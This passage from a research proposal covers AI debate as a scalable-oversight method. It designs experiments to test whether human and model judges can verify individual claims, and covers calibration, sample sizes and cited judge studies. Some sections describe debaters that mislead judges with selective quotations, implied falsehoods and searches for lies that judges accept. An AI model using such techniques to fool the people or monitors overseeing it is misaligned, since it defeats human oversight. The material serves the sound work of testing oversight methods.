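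Calibration compares judges' probabilities with how often they are right. If judges are well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 claims they consider 80% likely will be true. Michael and colleagues measured calibration for final verdicts. In human debates, judges' confidence differed from their accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points, compared with 17 in human consultancies. Judges who were at least 95% sure were right 88% of the time. Nobody knows whether they were similarly overconfident about single claims. Such overconfidence would matter most when judges accept false claims with near certainty.

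Agreement between judges shows whether a result belongs to the claim or to the person who happened to read it. The best judges in the human debates were far better than the rest. The top two were right in all 36 debates they judged between them, so a study with few judges could mistake their skill for a property of the claims. Researchers usually correct agreement for chance with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

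But judges can all agree and still be wrong. Zhou and Lin gave claims to three small language models without any reference text. All three models accepted the same false claim about 3 or 18 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent, depending on how the researchers had falsified the claims. When the same models could read a trustworthy reference, they never all accepted the same false claim. Without the readers' labels, high agreement among debate judges would therefore be weak evidence that they were right.

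A stricter score counts a correct judgement only if the judge had enough evidence to make it. *AVeriTeC*, a dataset of real-world claims, includes such a score to exclude lucky guesses. *Debating Truth* (2025) uses it to test models that check claims by debating them. In one condition, a version of the system classified 61.2% of claims correctly but scored only 46.8% when the evidence also had to be sufficient. The proposed study could make a similar correction using the readers' answers about quotations. The judge who gave 95% to claim 2 would get credit because the quotation supports it.

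### How many debates the study needs

Suppose researchers want to know whether judges are right about 90% or 95% of claims under two conditions, for example with different instructions. *Statistical primer* gives a standard formula for the number of claims needed in each condition:

*n* = [1.96·√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84·√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates and *p̄* is their average. The value 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With rates of 0.90 and 0.95, *n* is about 435. Error rates of 10% and 5% give the same *n*, and *Outcome measurements in orthopedic* gives 433 patients per group for a trial comparing second-operation rates of 5% and 10%.

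The formula assumes that every claim is independent, but a judge's errors within one debate may be correlated. The usual correction, which *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* explains for classes of students, multiplies the sample by a design effect:

design effect = 1 + *ρ*(*m* − 1)

With *m* = 6 claims per debate and a correlation *ρ* of 0.2 between them, the design effect is 2, so the study needs about 870 claims, or 145 debates, per condition. The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, at the upper end of what studies of students usually find. With a correlation of 0.5, the study would need about 254 debates per condition.

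Reading tests suggest that the correlation could be substantial. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recalculated the standard errors of language models' scores on tests that ask several questions about each passage. Grouping the questions by passage tripled the standard error on one test but raised it by only a tenth on another. Michael and colleagues held several debates about some stories, so researchers would have to group claims by story as well as by debate.

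These numbers apply to judges' accuracy over all claims, which is the least informative measure. If two of the six claims in each debate are false, distinguishing a false-acceptance rate of 10% from one of 5% takes about 261 debates. If each debate has one deciding claim, distinguishing 90% accuracy on those claims from 95% takes 435 debates. With 145 debates per condition, a study could distinguish 90% accuracy on deciding claims from about 78%, but not from a figure much closer to 90%. If judges in that study were right on about 55% of deciding claims, the margin of error would be about eight points either way, so the result would be consistent with guessing.

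The 154 published human debates would thus be barely enough for the overall comparison and too few for a fine comparison of deciding claims. If both groups judged the same claims, a correlation of 0.5 between their scores would halve the number needed, by Miller's formula. Having several judges rate each claim would also help. In one of Miller's examples, collecting two answers per question instead of one reduces the variance by a third, and collecting four reduces it by half. More answers can't reduce it by more than two-thirds in that example, because the variance from sampling the questions remains.

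### Tracing where an error arose

A judge's mistake about a claim could have several causes, and a fact-checking study shows how to separate them. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested a system that searches for evidence about a claim and gives up to eight passages to a language model acting as judge. Automatic rules then change the judge's verdict to "not enough information" if its reply does not support that verdict. The researchers saved the passages and verdicts at each stage for 293 claims, and compared the passages with evidence that human annotators had identified.

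The system first searched small collections that held only the annotators' evidence. It made 62 errors on claims for which such evidence existed, and in 56 of them the judge had all of it. When the system had to search the full collections, it made 90 such errors. In 37 of these the collection lacked some of the evidence, in 28 the search missed it, and in only 20 did the judge have all of it. For one of the three sets of claims, however, the second test could establish only that the judge had received passages from the right web pages. Most errors in the first test would need better judging to fix, but better evidence might fix many of those in the second.

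One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring what workers have contributed to the country. The search found a sentence saying that the holiday honours those contributions, and the judge concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was false. But the judge then entered "supported" as its verdict. Because the verdict contradicted the reasoning, a rule changed it to "not enough information", which was also wrong. A measure of the search would have recorded a success and final accuracy a failure, but neither would have shown that the judge first went wrong when it entered its verdict.

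Four of the study's steps carry over to debate:

- **Tracing the evidence.** Readers can mark the passages needed to judge each claim, and researchers can check whether the debaters quoted them. In the valve transcript, Bob left out the words "with the water still running", so the mistake about claim 4 belongs with missing evidence.
- **Recording the stages separately.** A judge who rates the deciding claim correctly but gives the wrong verdict has made a mistake in combining the claims, much like the Labor Day judge.
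- **Giving several judges the same evidence.** Pavlíček and colleagues gave fixed sets of passages to ten models. At least seven of the ten ended with "not enough information" for the same 26 claims, although the annotators had labelled each of these true or false. In a debate study, claims that nearly every judge gets wrong would deserve a second look, since either the claim is hard to check or the label is wrong.
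- **Repeating the test.** When the researchers sent their main judge identical requests a second time, it changed its verdict on 20 of 293 claims. Model judges in a debate study should rate each transcript more than once.

The comparison of search methods does not apply to debate, because human debaters do the searching and leave no record of passages they found but decided not to quote. The automatic rules do not apply either, since nothing overrides a debate judge's verdict. Pavlíček and colleagues also caution that a missing passage may not have caused the error, because other evidence might have been enough. Nobody had written the passages to mislead their system, but a debater may leave out the crucial words on purpose.

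### When splitting loses the lie

Alice could mislead the judge without making a false claim. Suppose she says that Dessa had the wrench and that the water stopped. Both statements are true, but together they falsely suggest that Dessa stopped it. Anyone who checks the two claims separately will mark both as true and miss the false suggestion.

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) built 1,303 test cases around this problem in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*. They had a model break accurate summaries of books and television episodes into events and retell the events in the wrong order. In one example, a man is violent, and then his girlfriend leaves him and goes out with someone else. Putting her outing first makes it look like the cause of the violence. A model that checked one fact at a time scored 50.5 at telling accurate summaries from these retellings, where guessing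 scores 50. The same model scored 64.2 when it compared whole texts. Zheng and colleagues improved on claim-by-claim methods by also checking the order of events, but debaters can imply things in many other ways. A more general remedy is to add whatever each speech implies to its list of claims, and have a second person confirm that the list conveys everything the speech did.

How finely researchers split the text into claims also affects the results. *Molecular Facts* (2024) cites a comparison in which one method found an average of 20.2 claims in a biography and another found 32.9. A sentence saying that an athlete won a medal at the 1986 European championships could count as one claim, or as three about the medal, the event and the date. Splitting each of the 145 debates into twelve claims instead of six, still with only one deciding claim, would raise overall accuracy from 90% to 93.5%,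 even if judges were still right about 97% of incidental claims and 55% of deciding ones. Researchers should therefore fix the splitting rules before anyone labels a claim, and give more weight to accuracy on deciding claims, which would stay at 55%.

*TriQua* (2026) includes some useful rules in its instructions to a model that splits texts into claims. The model sees the question and context but does not split them, and it keeps words such as "not" inside the claim they belong to. It treats a reported opinion as the claim that somebody holds it. By that rule, "Maro said he never touched it" is a true claim about what Maro said, and whether he was honest is a separate claim.

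### When readers disagree about the labels

Even people who have read the whole text disagree about some claims. For two of their books, Kim and colleagues had a second reader label 115 claims, and the two readers agreed on 91.3% of them. Kappa was only 0.62, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 77% agreement, because most of the claims were faithful to the book. If there were only two labels and both readers made mistakes equally often and independently, each would have mislabelled about 4.6% of the claims. A perfect judge would then score only about 95% against one reader's labels, so comparing 90% accuracy with 95% would require more accurate labels.

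A third reader could settle some disagreements, but readers can also reasonably disagree about what a text means. One reader in the book study knew at once whether a claim about a theme was true, but struggled to find a quotation that proved it. Debaters probably make more interpretive claims than summarisers do, because these give the debater defending the wrong answer something to argue. Leaving out every disputed claim would remove many of the hardest ones and make the judges look more accurate than they are. Researchers could report results with and without the disputed claims, and compare the judge's probability for each disputed claim with the share of readers who call it true.

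Labelling claims with language models would be cheaper. In 2024 Kim and colleagues got their best results by giving Claude 3 Opus a whole book and one claim at a time, but its F1 score for unfaithful claims was only 58.2%. Today's models are much more capable, but researchers would still need a sample of human labels to find out how often the models mislabel the claims debaters dispute.

### When rating claims changes the verdict

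A judge who is given a list of claims knows what to check. Even a judge who would never have thought about the wrench has to consider it once it appears as claim 4. Psychologists have studied a related effect, in which asking people how confident they are changes how well they do on a task. *Confidence judgments interfere with perceptual decision making* cites evidence both for and against this effect. *Do confidence ratings prime confidence?* traces the effect on a reasoning test to repeatedly showing people the word "confident". Asking judges how likely a claim is to be true would therefore be safer than asking how confident they feel.

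Careful wording cannot remove the effect of the list itself, so the proposed study has a second group that gives a verdict without rating claims. If 88% of the judges who rate claims reach the right verdict but only 80% of the others do, the list probably helped. The ratings would then show what judges can do when somebody points them to the claims, not what they do on their own. The second group's answers about which claim decided the verdict are better evidence of what judges do on their own, although people may give a reason they thought of afterwards. Researchers could count how often these judges name the claim that the readers marked as decisive.

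### From stories to science

A short story contains all the evidence for a claim about its plot, such as who shut a valve. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that debate might work differently on questions that draw on much more knowledge, and Carro and colleagues describe the reading task behind *QuALITY* as not particularly complex. A 5% false-acceptance rate on claims about stories would therefore be weak evidence of how often judges would accept false claims in physics.

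Even so, claims about stories can be hard to check. About half the unfaithful claims that Kim and colleagues classified took indirect reasoning to refute, because no passage contradicted them outright. Researchers could compare judges' accuracy on these claims with their accuracy on claims that a single sentence settles. If judges fail on the indirect claims in stories, there is little reason to expect them to do better in science.

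The science and technology debates by Carro and colleagues would make a good second test. People's accuracy before the debate was about 48%, so judges start with almost as little knowledge as they do with a hidden story. But experts would have to label the claims using published sources, which would take longer than reading a story. The debaters also had no verified quotations to offer. If judges did worse on these claims, researchers could not tell whether the subject or the missing quotations caused the difference unless they also ran science debates in which the debaters could quote their sources.

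## Designs that remove one source of accuracy at a time

A judge could rate every claim in a transcript correctly and still decide the debate for another reason, such as Alice changing the subject in the valve debate.

Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, found a gap of this kind in language models used for fact-checking. The models chose among four verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence and not enough evidence. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia (low oxygen). The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about lung patients who wear N95 masks for long periods. A panel of three models answered "refuted" with an average confidence of 96%. On 150 claims with conflicting evidence, four other models picked one side between 21% and 48% of the time. Xu then asked the models, in a fresh session, only whether the evidence pointed both ways. Two of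 them gave answers reliable enough to use and recognised the conflict in about two-thirds of the claims where their own verdicts had ignored it.

Researchers can find out what a verdict depends on by changing one thing and seeing whether the verdict changes. The detective-story experiment by Liu and colleagues is a good model because they rewrote only one side's turns. Six experiments of this kind would help show how much of judges' accuracy comes from verifying the deciding claim and how much comes from following indirect cues. Both probably contribute, so the size of each effect matters.

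### Show only the disputed claim and its evidence

Researchers show one group of judges the deciding claim from a finished debate, with every extract that either debater quoted about it and nothing else. Half of these judges would see Bob's claim that Maro turned the wrench until the water stopped, and half would see a false rival claim that Dessa did. A second group rates the same claims after reading the whole transcript. A third group rates them without any evidence, which shows how accurately judges can rate claims by plausibility alone.

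The group with the claim and extracts should do about as well as the group with the transcript if judges succeed by checking, but its accuracy should fall towards that of the group with no evidence if they succeed through cues.

This experiment also comes closest of the six to giving the judge the job it has in the theory, which is to rule on a leaf claim. Li and colleagues note that asking the judge about every leaf of an argument takes *q*^*d* questions, where *q* is the number of subclaims at each split and *d* is the number of layers. With ten subclaims at each split and four layers, that is 10,000 questions, and debate is supposed to avoid nearly all of them.

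Changing the evidence judges see can greatly affect their accuracy. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), researchers inserted known errors into the work of an AI agent that used patients' health records, and language models judged the result. The study's discrimination score is zero when judges cannot tell faulty work from correct work. Judges who saw only the agent's final answer scored −0.01 on errors that left the answer unchanged, and they flagged 56% of the correct work. Judges who saw the agent's actions scored 0.39 higher when they also saw what the record system had returned. Judges who saw everything scored 0.75. Seeing the agent's reasoning did not improve the score overall, and it made judges worse at catching misreported clinical values. The judges evidently used the records when they had them, but nobody had chosen the errors to deceive the judges.

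Removing the transcript could raise accuracy. In Elasky and Nakasako's experiment, GPT-5-nano judged pairs of programs written by GPT-5-mini and could accept both, one or neither. It accepted wrong programs 30% of the time when it saw only the programs, 39% when each came with a separate defence, and 90% after a debate. When both programs were wrong, its verdict was correct in 62% of cases with separate defences and 11% with a debate. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that seeing two confident debaters answer each other's objections led the judge to conclude that one of them must be right. A similar result for leaf claims would be evidence against showing judges whole transcripts, but it would not show that the claims were unverifiable.

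The main weakness of this design is that judges lose context. A judge who reads "Maro taking the wrench from her and turning until it stopped" has to know who "her" and what "it" refer to, and may fail because that information is missing rather than because the cues are. Giving all three groups the same short, neutral summary of the story would reduce the problem. Even then, a good result would show only that judges can check the claim when it is put in front of them, not that readers of the whole transcript do so.

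### Can collaboration find the disputed claim?

Somebody has to identify the deciding claim, which the debaters in a free-form debate may never state clearly. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible method. Two expert models that gave different answers to a question work together instead of competing. On each turn they identify a crux, which is a disputed premise, inference or subquestion behind their disagreement. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree, or after five turns.

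Weak judges were right 62.1% of the time on average with this method, compared with 49.2% after a debate and 57.0% after reading separate arguments from the two experts. The experts agreed in the end on all but 12 of about 620 questions, and the judges adopted the agreed answer at least 99.5% of the time. The judges' accuracy with this method therefore mostly reflects how often the experts agreed on the right answer, and is weak evidence of the judges' own ability.

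Jiang and colleagues also assume that the experts generally follow instructions and reason reliably. A debater who wanted to mislead could propose a harmless crux, such as the age of the pump.

The method could still help researchers prepare the claim-only experiment. After a debate ends, two models that have read the story could look for the crux, and human readers could confirm that it settles the answer. The judge would then see the crux and the debaters' evidence. Researchers would have to withhold the two models' conclusions about the crux, since these judges nearly always followed an answer the models agreed on.

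### Hide replies at random

A judge can treat an opponent's silence as evidence that a claim is true only if opponents answer false claims more often than true ones. Suppose a debate has equal numbers of true and false claims, and opponents leave 80% of the true ones unanswered but only 20% of the false ones. An unanswered claim is then four times as likely to be true as false.

Deleting some replies at random would weaken this cue without removing it. If software deleted half of all replies and left no mark, 90% of the true claims and 60% of the false ones would appear unanswered, so true claims would still be 1.5 times as likely as false ones to appear unanswered. Researchers can remove the information completely by selecting claims by coin toss and putting the notice "Reply hidden at random, if there was one" after each selected claim in place of any reply, so that the notice appears equally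 often after true and false claims.

A second group of judges reads the same text without the notices, so every hidden reply looks like silence. The evidence is identical, so any difference between the groups comes from what judges infer when nobody seems to answer. Judges who check claims against the extracts should accept them at the same rate in both groups, while those who rely on silence should accept more claims, including false ones, when the notices are missing. Omitting the notices briefly deceives the second group, and researchers would have to explain the deception afterwards.

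The design's main weakness is that replies also contain evidence, so hiding Bob's reply might hide the sentence about the wrench. Both groups would lack that sentence, so they could still be compared fairly with each other, but not with people who read the complete debate. Listing the quotations from hidden replies at the end of the transcript would help.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports a simpler test that removed all rebuttals from debates about code and grid puzzles. The judges' performance did not measurably change, and the critic's opening position provided almost all of the benefit. But the opening position still revealed whether the critic disagreed with the proposer, so the judges still had the most obvious cue.

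### Change one property of a quotation

A quotation can be genuine or invented, relevant or irrelevant to the claim, and fair or misleading about what happened. Researchers can vary these three properties separately while leaving the argument around the quotation unchanged. Here are five versions of the evidence Alice might offer for her claim that Dessa shut the valve:

| Quotation | Genuine | Relevant | Fair |
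|---|---|---|---|
| "She had shut the valve herself, or so she had believed all morning" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "She had shut the valve herself" | Yes | Yes | No |
| "The pump was older than either of them" | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Dessa thought she had closed it, but she was wrong" | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Dessa closed it while Maro watched" | No | Yes | No |

The first version is the control. The fourth is invented but gives a true picture of events, so researchers can vary fairness separately from genuineness. Combining genuineness, relevance and fairness in every way gives eight versions, and each verdict then contributes to all three comparisons. With 240 verdicts split evenly among the versions, researchers could compare 120 verdicts on genuine quotations with 120 on invented ones, and make comparisons of the same size for relevance and fairness.

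Judges who check what a quotation supports should accept Alice's claim less often when the quotation is about the pump. They should also find the full sentence about Dessa less convincing than the shortened one, because the full sentence casts doubt on her memory. Judges who are impressed just because there is a quotation should respond to all five in much the same way. Only half the debates should show the software's verified labels. If they all did, the comparison of genuine and invented quotations would only show whether judges trust the software.

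A judge who has not read the story cannot tell that the second quotation is cut short, so if it persuades them, their mistake comes from the evidence they received. Some judges should therefore also see the opponent quote the rest of the sentence. If the shortened quotation still persuades them, they have failed to use evidence they had, like the weakened judge that was persuaded by Bob's invented quotations in the training experiments by Kenton and colleagues.

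### Tell the judge whether the deciding claim is true

In this experiment, one group of judges gets a note in which someone who has read the story confirms that Maro turned the wrench until the water stopped. A control group gets an equally reliable note about an incidental claim, such as the pump's age, so that both groups have outside help.

Suppose 84% of verdicts are right with the incidental note and 96% with the note about the deciding claim. Then of the 16 wrong verdicts per 100 with the incidental note, about 12 came from judges failing to work out whether the deciding claim was true. The other four came from judges drawing the wrong conclusion even after learning the truth about it, as some did when they had a claim oracle. If judges were already working out whether the deciding claim was true by checking it, the note about that claim should make little difference.

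But the experiment doesn't show how judges reached the verdicts that were already right. The three hypothetical judges who each score 84% would all approach 100% with the note. To tell them apart, researchers could add some false notes, warn every judge that one note in five is wrong, and ask judges who overrule a note to mark the passage that convinced them. A judge who checked the claim can mark the passage that mentions the wrench, while one who followed cues should either accept the false note more often or overrule it without being able to cite good evidence.

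The main danger is that the truth about the deciding claim almost gives away the answer, so judges may match the two without reading the argument. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, measured this effect in eight language models that looked for errors in 237 worked solutions to difficult physics problems. The errors were real mistakes by other models, and reviewers had labelled the first false step in each faulty solution. When the researchers gave the models the correct final answer, average balanced accuracy rose from 64% to 80%. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty solutions flagged and the share of sound ones passed.)

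Most of that improvement came from comparing answers. The models' detection rate rose by 30 percentage points on faulty solutions that ended in a wrong answer, but there was no evidence of improvement on the 24 solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

Yeadon and colleagues then left the solutions unchanged but lied to the models about the correct answer. When they certified a solution's wrong answer as correct, the rate at which seven models flagged the solution was 66 percentage points lower than when the models had the true answer, and 39 points lower than when they had no answer. When the solution was sound but the researchers certified a wrong answer as correct, flagging rose by 58 points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the models placed the supposed error at a step in the middle of the reasoning, apparently finding a fault to fit the answer they had been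 given.

A debate judge might do the same with a note about the deciding claim, and even give a plausible reason for it. The note should therefore concern a claim at least one inference away from the answer. Readers should also check whether any passage the judge marks bears on the claim.

### Point to a flaw in a known place

An opponent can help a judge by showing where an argument fails. Researchers can imitate this by giving some judges an argument with one step highlighted as disputed and giving others the same argument unmarked. Each argument also needs a repaired version with the same step highlighted, so that a highlight doesn't always mean a flaw.

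If judges do well only when the step is highlighted, they can verify it but cannot find it, and debate could be a good remedy. If they do badly even with the highlight, they cannot verify the step under these conditions. If they do equally well without the highlight, they did not need an opponent to direct them to the step.

Finding a mistake and correcting it can be very different skills. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) found in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* that the language models of the time struggled to locate logical mistakes but corrected them well once given the location. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models still struggled to locate errors even when they could consult a reference solution.

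Judges can still miss an error when they are shown the step that contains it. *EngTrace* (2025) describes a test in which researchers planted 60 conceptual errors, such as a misstated formula, in sound engineering solutions. They showed four model judges each altered step and, separately, the original step. A judge got credit only if it flagged the altered step and not the original. The judges labelled at most about a third of the conceptual errors as errors. If a debate had narrowed to one of the errors they missed, it would have ended in a claim these judges could not check.

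A hint about the kind of flaw can matter as much as a hint about its location. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a model judge detected between 31% and 90% of missing premises, depending on its instructions. One version asked only whether the reasoning contained an error, and another told the judge to check for a missing premise. Missing evidence was also the main reason false claims passed in Ought's experiment with film reviews. A highlight in a debate study should therefore mark the step without naming the type of error.

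*FindTheFlaws* is the best existing material for this experiment. It has five datasets, one of which covers law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language with a logic-based grammar. Experts marked about 2,400 samples as reliable. The table shows how often the best model tested could identify the specific error in a flawed sample, and how well an expert or a substitute for one did.

| Subject | Reliable samples | Best model | Comparison |
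|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 222 | 80% | 34% |
| Science | 382 | 69% | 79% |
| Mathematics | 190 | 87% | 91% |
| Programming | 1,266 | 77% | 60% |
| Law | 40 | 82% | 59% |
| Lojban | 120 | 87% | 87% |
| Surgery | 212 | 82% | 85% |

For science and mathematics, the comparison is the model o3 when given both the correct and the flawed solution. For medicine, it is a single clinician, and a group might have done better. The programming scores come from a task about arguments over whether a program works. All the models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones would probably do better as critics. The weakest of them, Llama 3.3 70B, could still serve as a judge.

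Some models were good at noticing that a solution was flawed but much worse at identifying the flaw. On the science questions, GPT-4o classified solutions about as well as Claude Opus 4 but was less able to name the error. *FindTheFlaws* also contains programming arguments that reach the right conclusion about a program but misidentify what is wrong with it. The best model explained the problem with these arguments only 40% of the time, and experts only 26%. Errors like these can't be detected by measuring final accuracy alone, but the experts' low agreement suggests that some labels are ambiguous.

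The science and mathematics sets are a better place to start. They contain 286 flawed solutions and 286 correct ones, all written out in steps. Researchers would have to write a repaired version of each flawed step and test whether a critic's false objection to that version persuades the judge.

The main weakness of this design, however, is that planted errors can be detectable from their wording alone. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) examined records of AI agents in which one step contained an error. A simple classifier based on word frequencies assessed each step separately and picked the most suspicious one. For one system, where researchers had injected the errors, it found the faulty step in all 311 records. For another, it found the faulty step in 95% of 3,276 records. In the first system, some of the strongest clues were ordinary words such as "already", "so" and "now". A judge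 could use the same clues without checking whether any step was correct. Before using *FindTheFlaws*, researchers should run a similar classifier on it and discard or rewrite the steps it can identify.

### Let debaters search for lies that work

A planted flaw, even a well-disguised one, differs from a flaw that a debater chose because it fools the judge. *FindTheFlaws* acknowledges that its errors may not resemble the errors of deceptive models or models trained in debate. In the last experiment, a debater writes many false claims about a story, tests them on a judge, and keeps the one that the judge accepts most readily.

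Suppose the judge accepts 10% of false claims on average, independently of one another. A debater who writes 20 false claims has an 88% chance of finding at least one that the judge accepts. If the rate is 1%, the chance is still 18%.

Some of the false claims the debater selects will have passed by luck, so researchers must show them to fresh judges of the same kind, or to the same model in new runs. Acceptance will fall back to 10% if luck was the only reason, but stay high if the claim exploits a real weakness. The experiment also needs two controls, a false claim picked at random from the same 20 and a true claim that the debater chose from 20 true ones in the same way. Researchers can then repeat the search with 5, 20 and 100 candidates. As the search grows, false acceptance should stay low if judges can verify the claims, and climb towards the rate for true claims if they cannot.

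Training a debater would search more thoroughly for false claims the judge would accept, but the result depends on what the training rewards. Kenton and colleagues instructed a debater, Alice, to give wrong answers and then trained it to convince the judge. It gradually stopped following the instruction and solved the problems correctly, probably because that was an easier way to win. This is encouraging for debate, but it also means that rewarding a debater just for convincing the judge may never reveal which false claims the judge would accept. For this experiment, researchers would have to assign the debater false claims and reward it only when the judge accepts them, which requires questions with known answers.

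The opponent should also be able to choose the best of several drafts. Elasky and Nakasako had models write four versions of each speech and keep the most promising. On one set of hard grid puzzles, this made the judge about 15 percentage points less likely to endorse a wrong answer after a debate. Selection can also help the honest side, so a claim that fools a judge who reads it alone might fail once a skilled opponent replies. Researchers should test the chosen claims both with and without a reply.

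A search that finds nothing is weak evidence, because a better debater might have succeeded. Searching against people is also slow and expensive. Researchers could search against language models first and then test the most promising claims on people, much as Liu and colleagues used six models to screen their rewritten debates. This works only to the extent that the same things mislead both people and models.

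### What would count against verifiability

| Experiment | Result that would count against claim-level verifiability |
|---|---|
| Show only the claim and its evidence | Judges do no better than those who see the claim without evidence |
| Hide replies at random | Judges accept many more claims, false ones included, when the notices are missing |
| Vary the quotations | An irrelevant quotation, or a misleading one that the opponent has completed, persuades judges as often as a fair and relevant one |
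| Reveal the truth about the deciding claim | Most wrong verdicts disappear, and judges seldom overrule false notes with good evidence |
| Point to a known flaw | Judges who know where to look still cannot tell the flawed step from the repaired one |
| Search for lies that work | Fresh judges accept the chosen false claims nearly as often as the chosen true ones |

The claim-only experiment should come first, because it needs no new debates and directly measures how often judges accept true claims and how often they accept false ones. By the usual sample-size formula, about 100 independent claims per group would be enough to detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 75%. The 154 human debates that Michael and colleagues published could supply that many.

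The search for lies should come second. It can use the same format of one claim with its evidence. The published transcripts can't replace it, because none of those debaters could try hundreds of falsehoods on the judge. If judges readily accept the lies it finds, even when an honest opponent replies, it matters much less how far silence or quotations contributed to their accuracy on ordinary claims.
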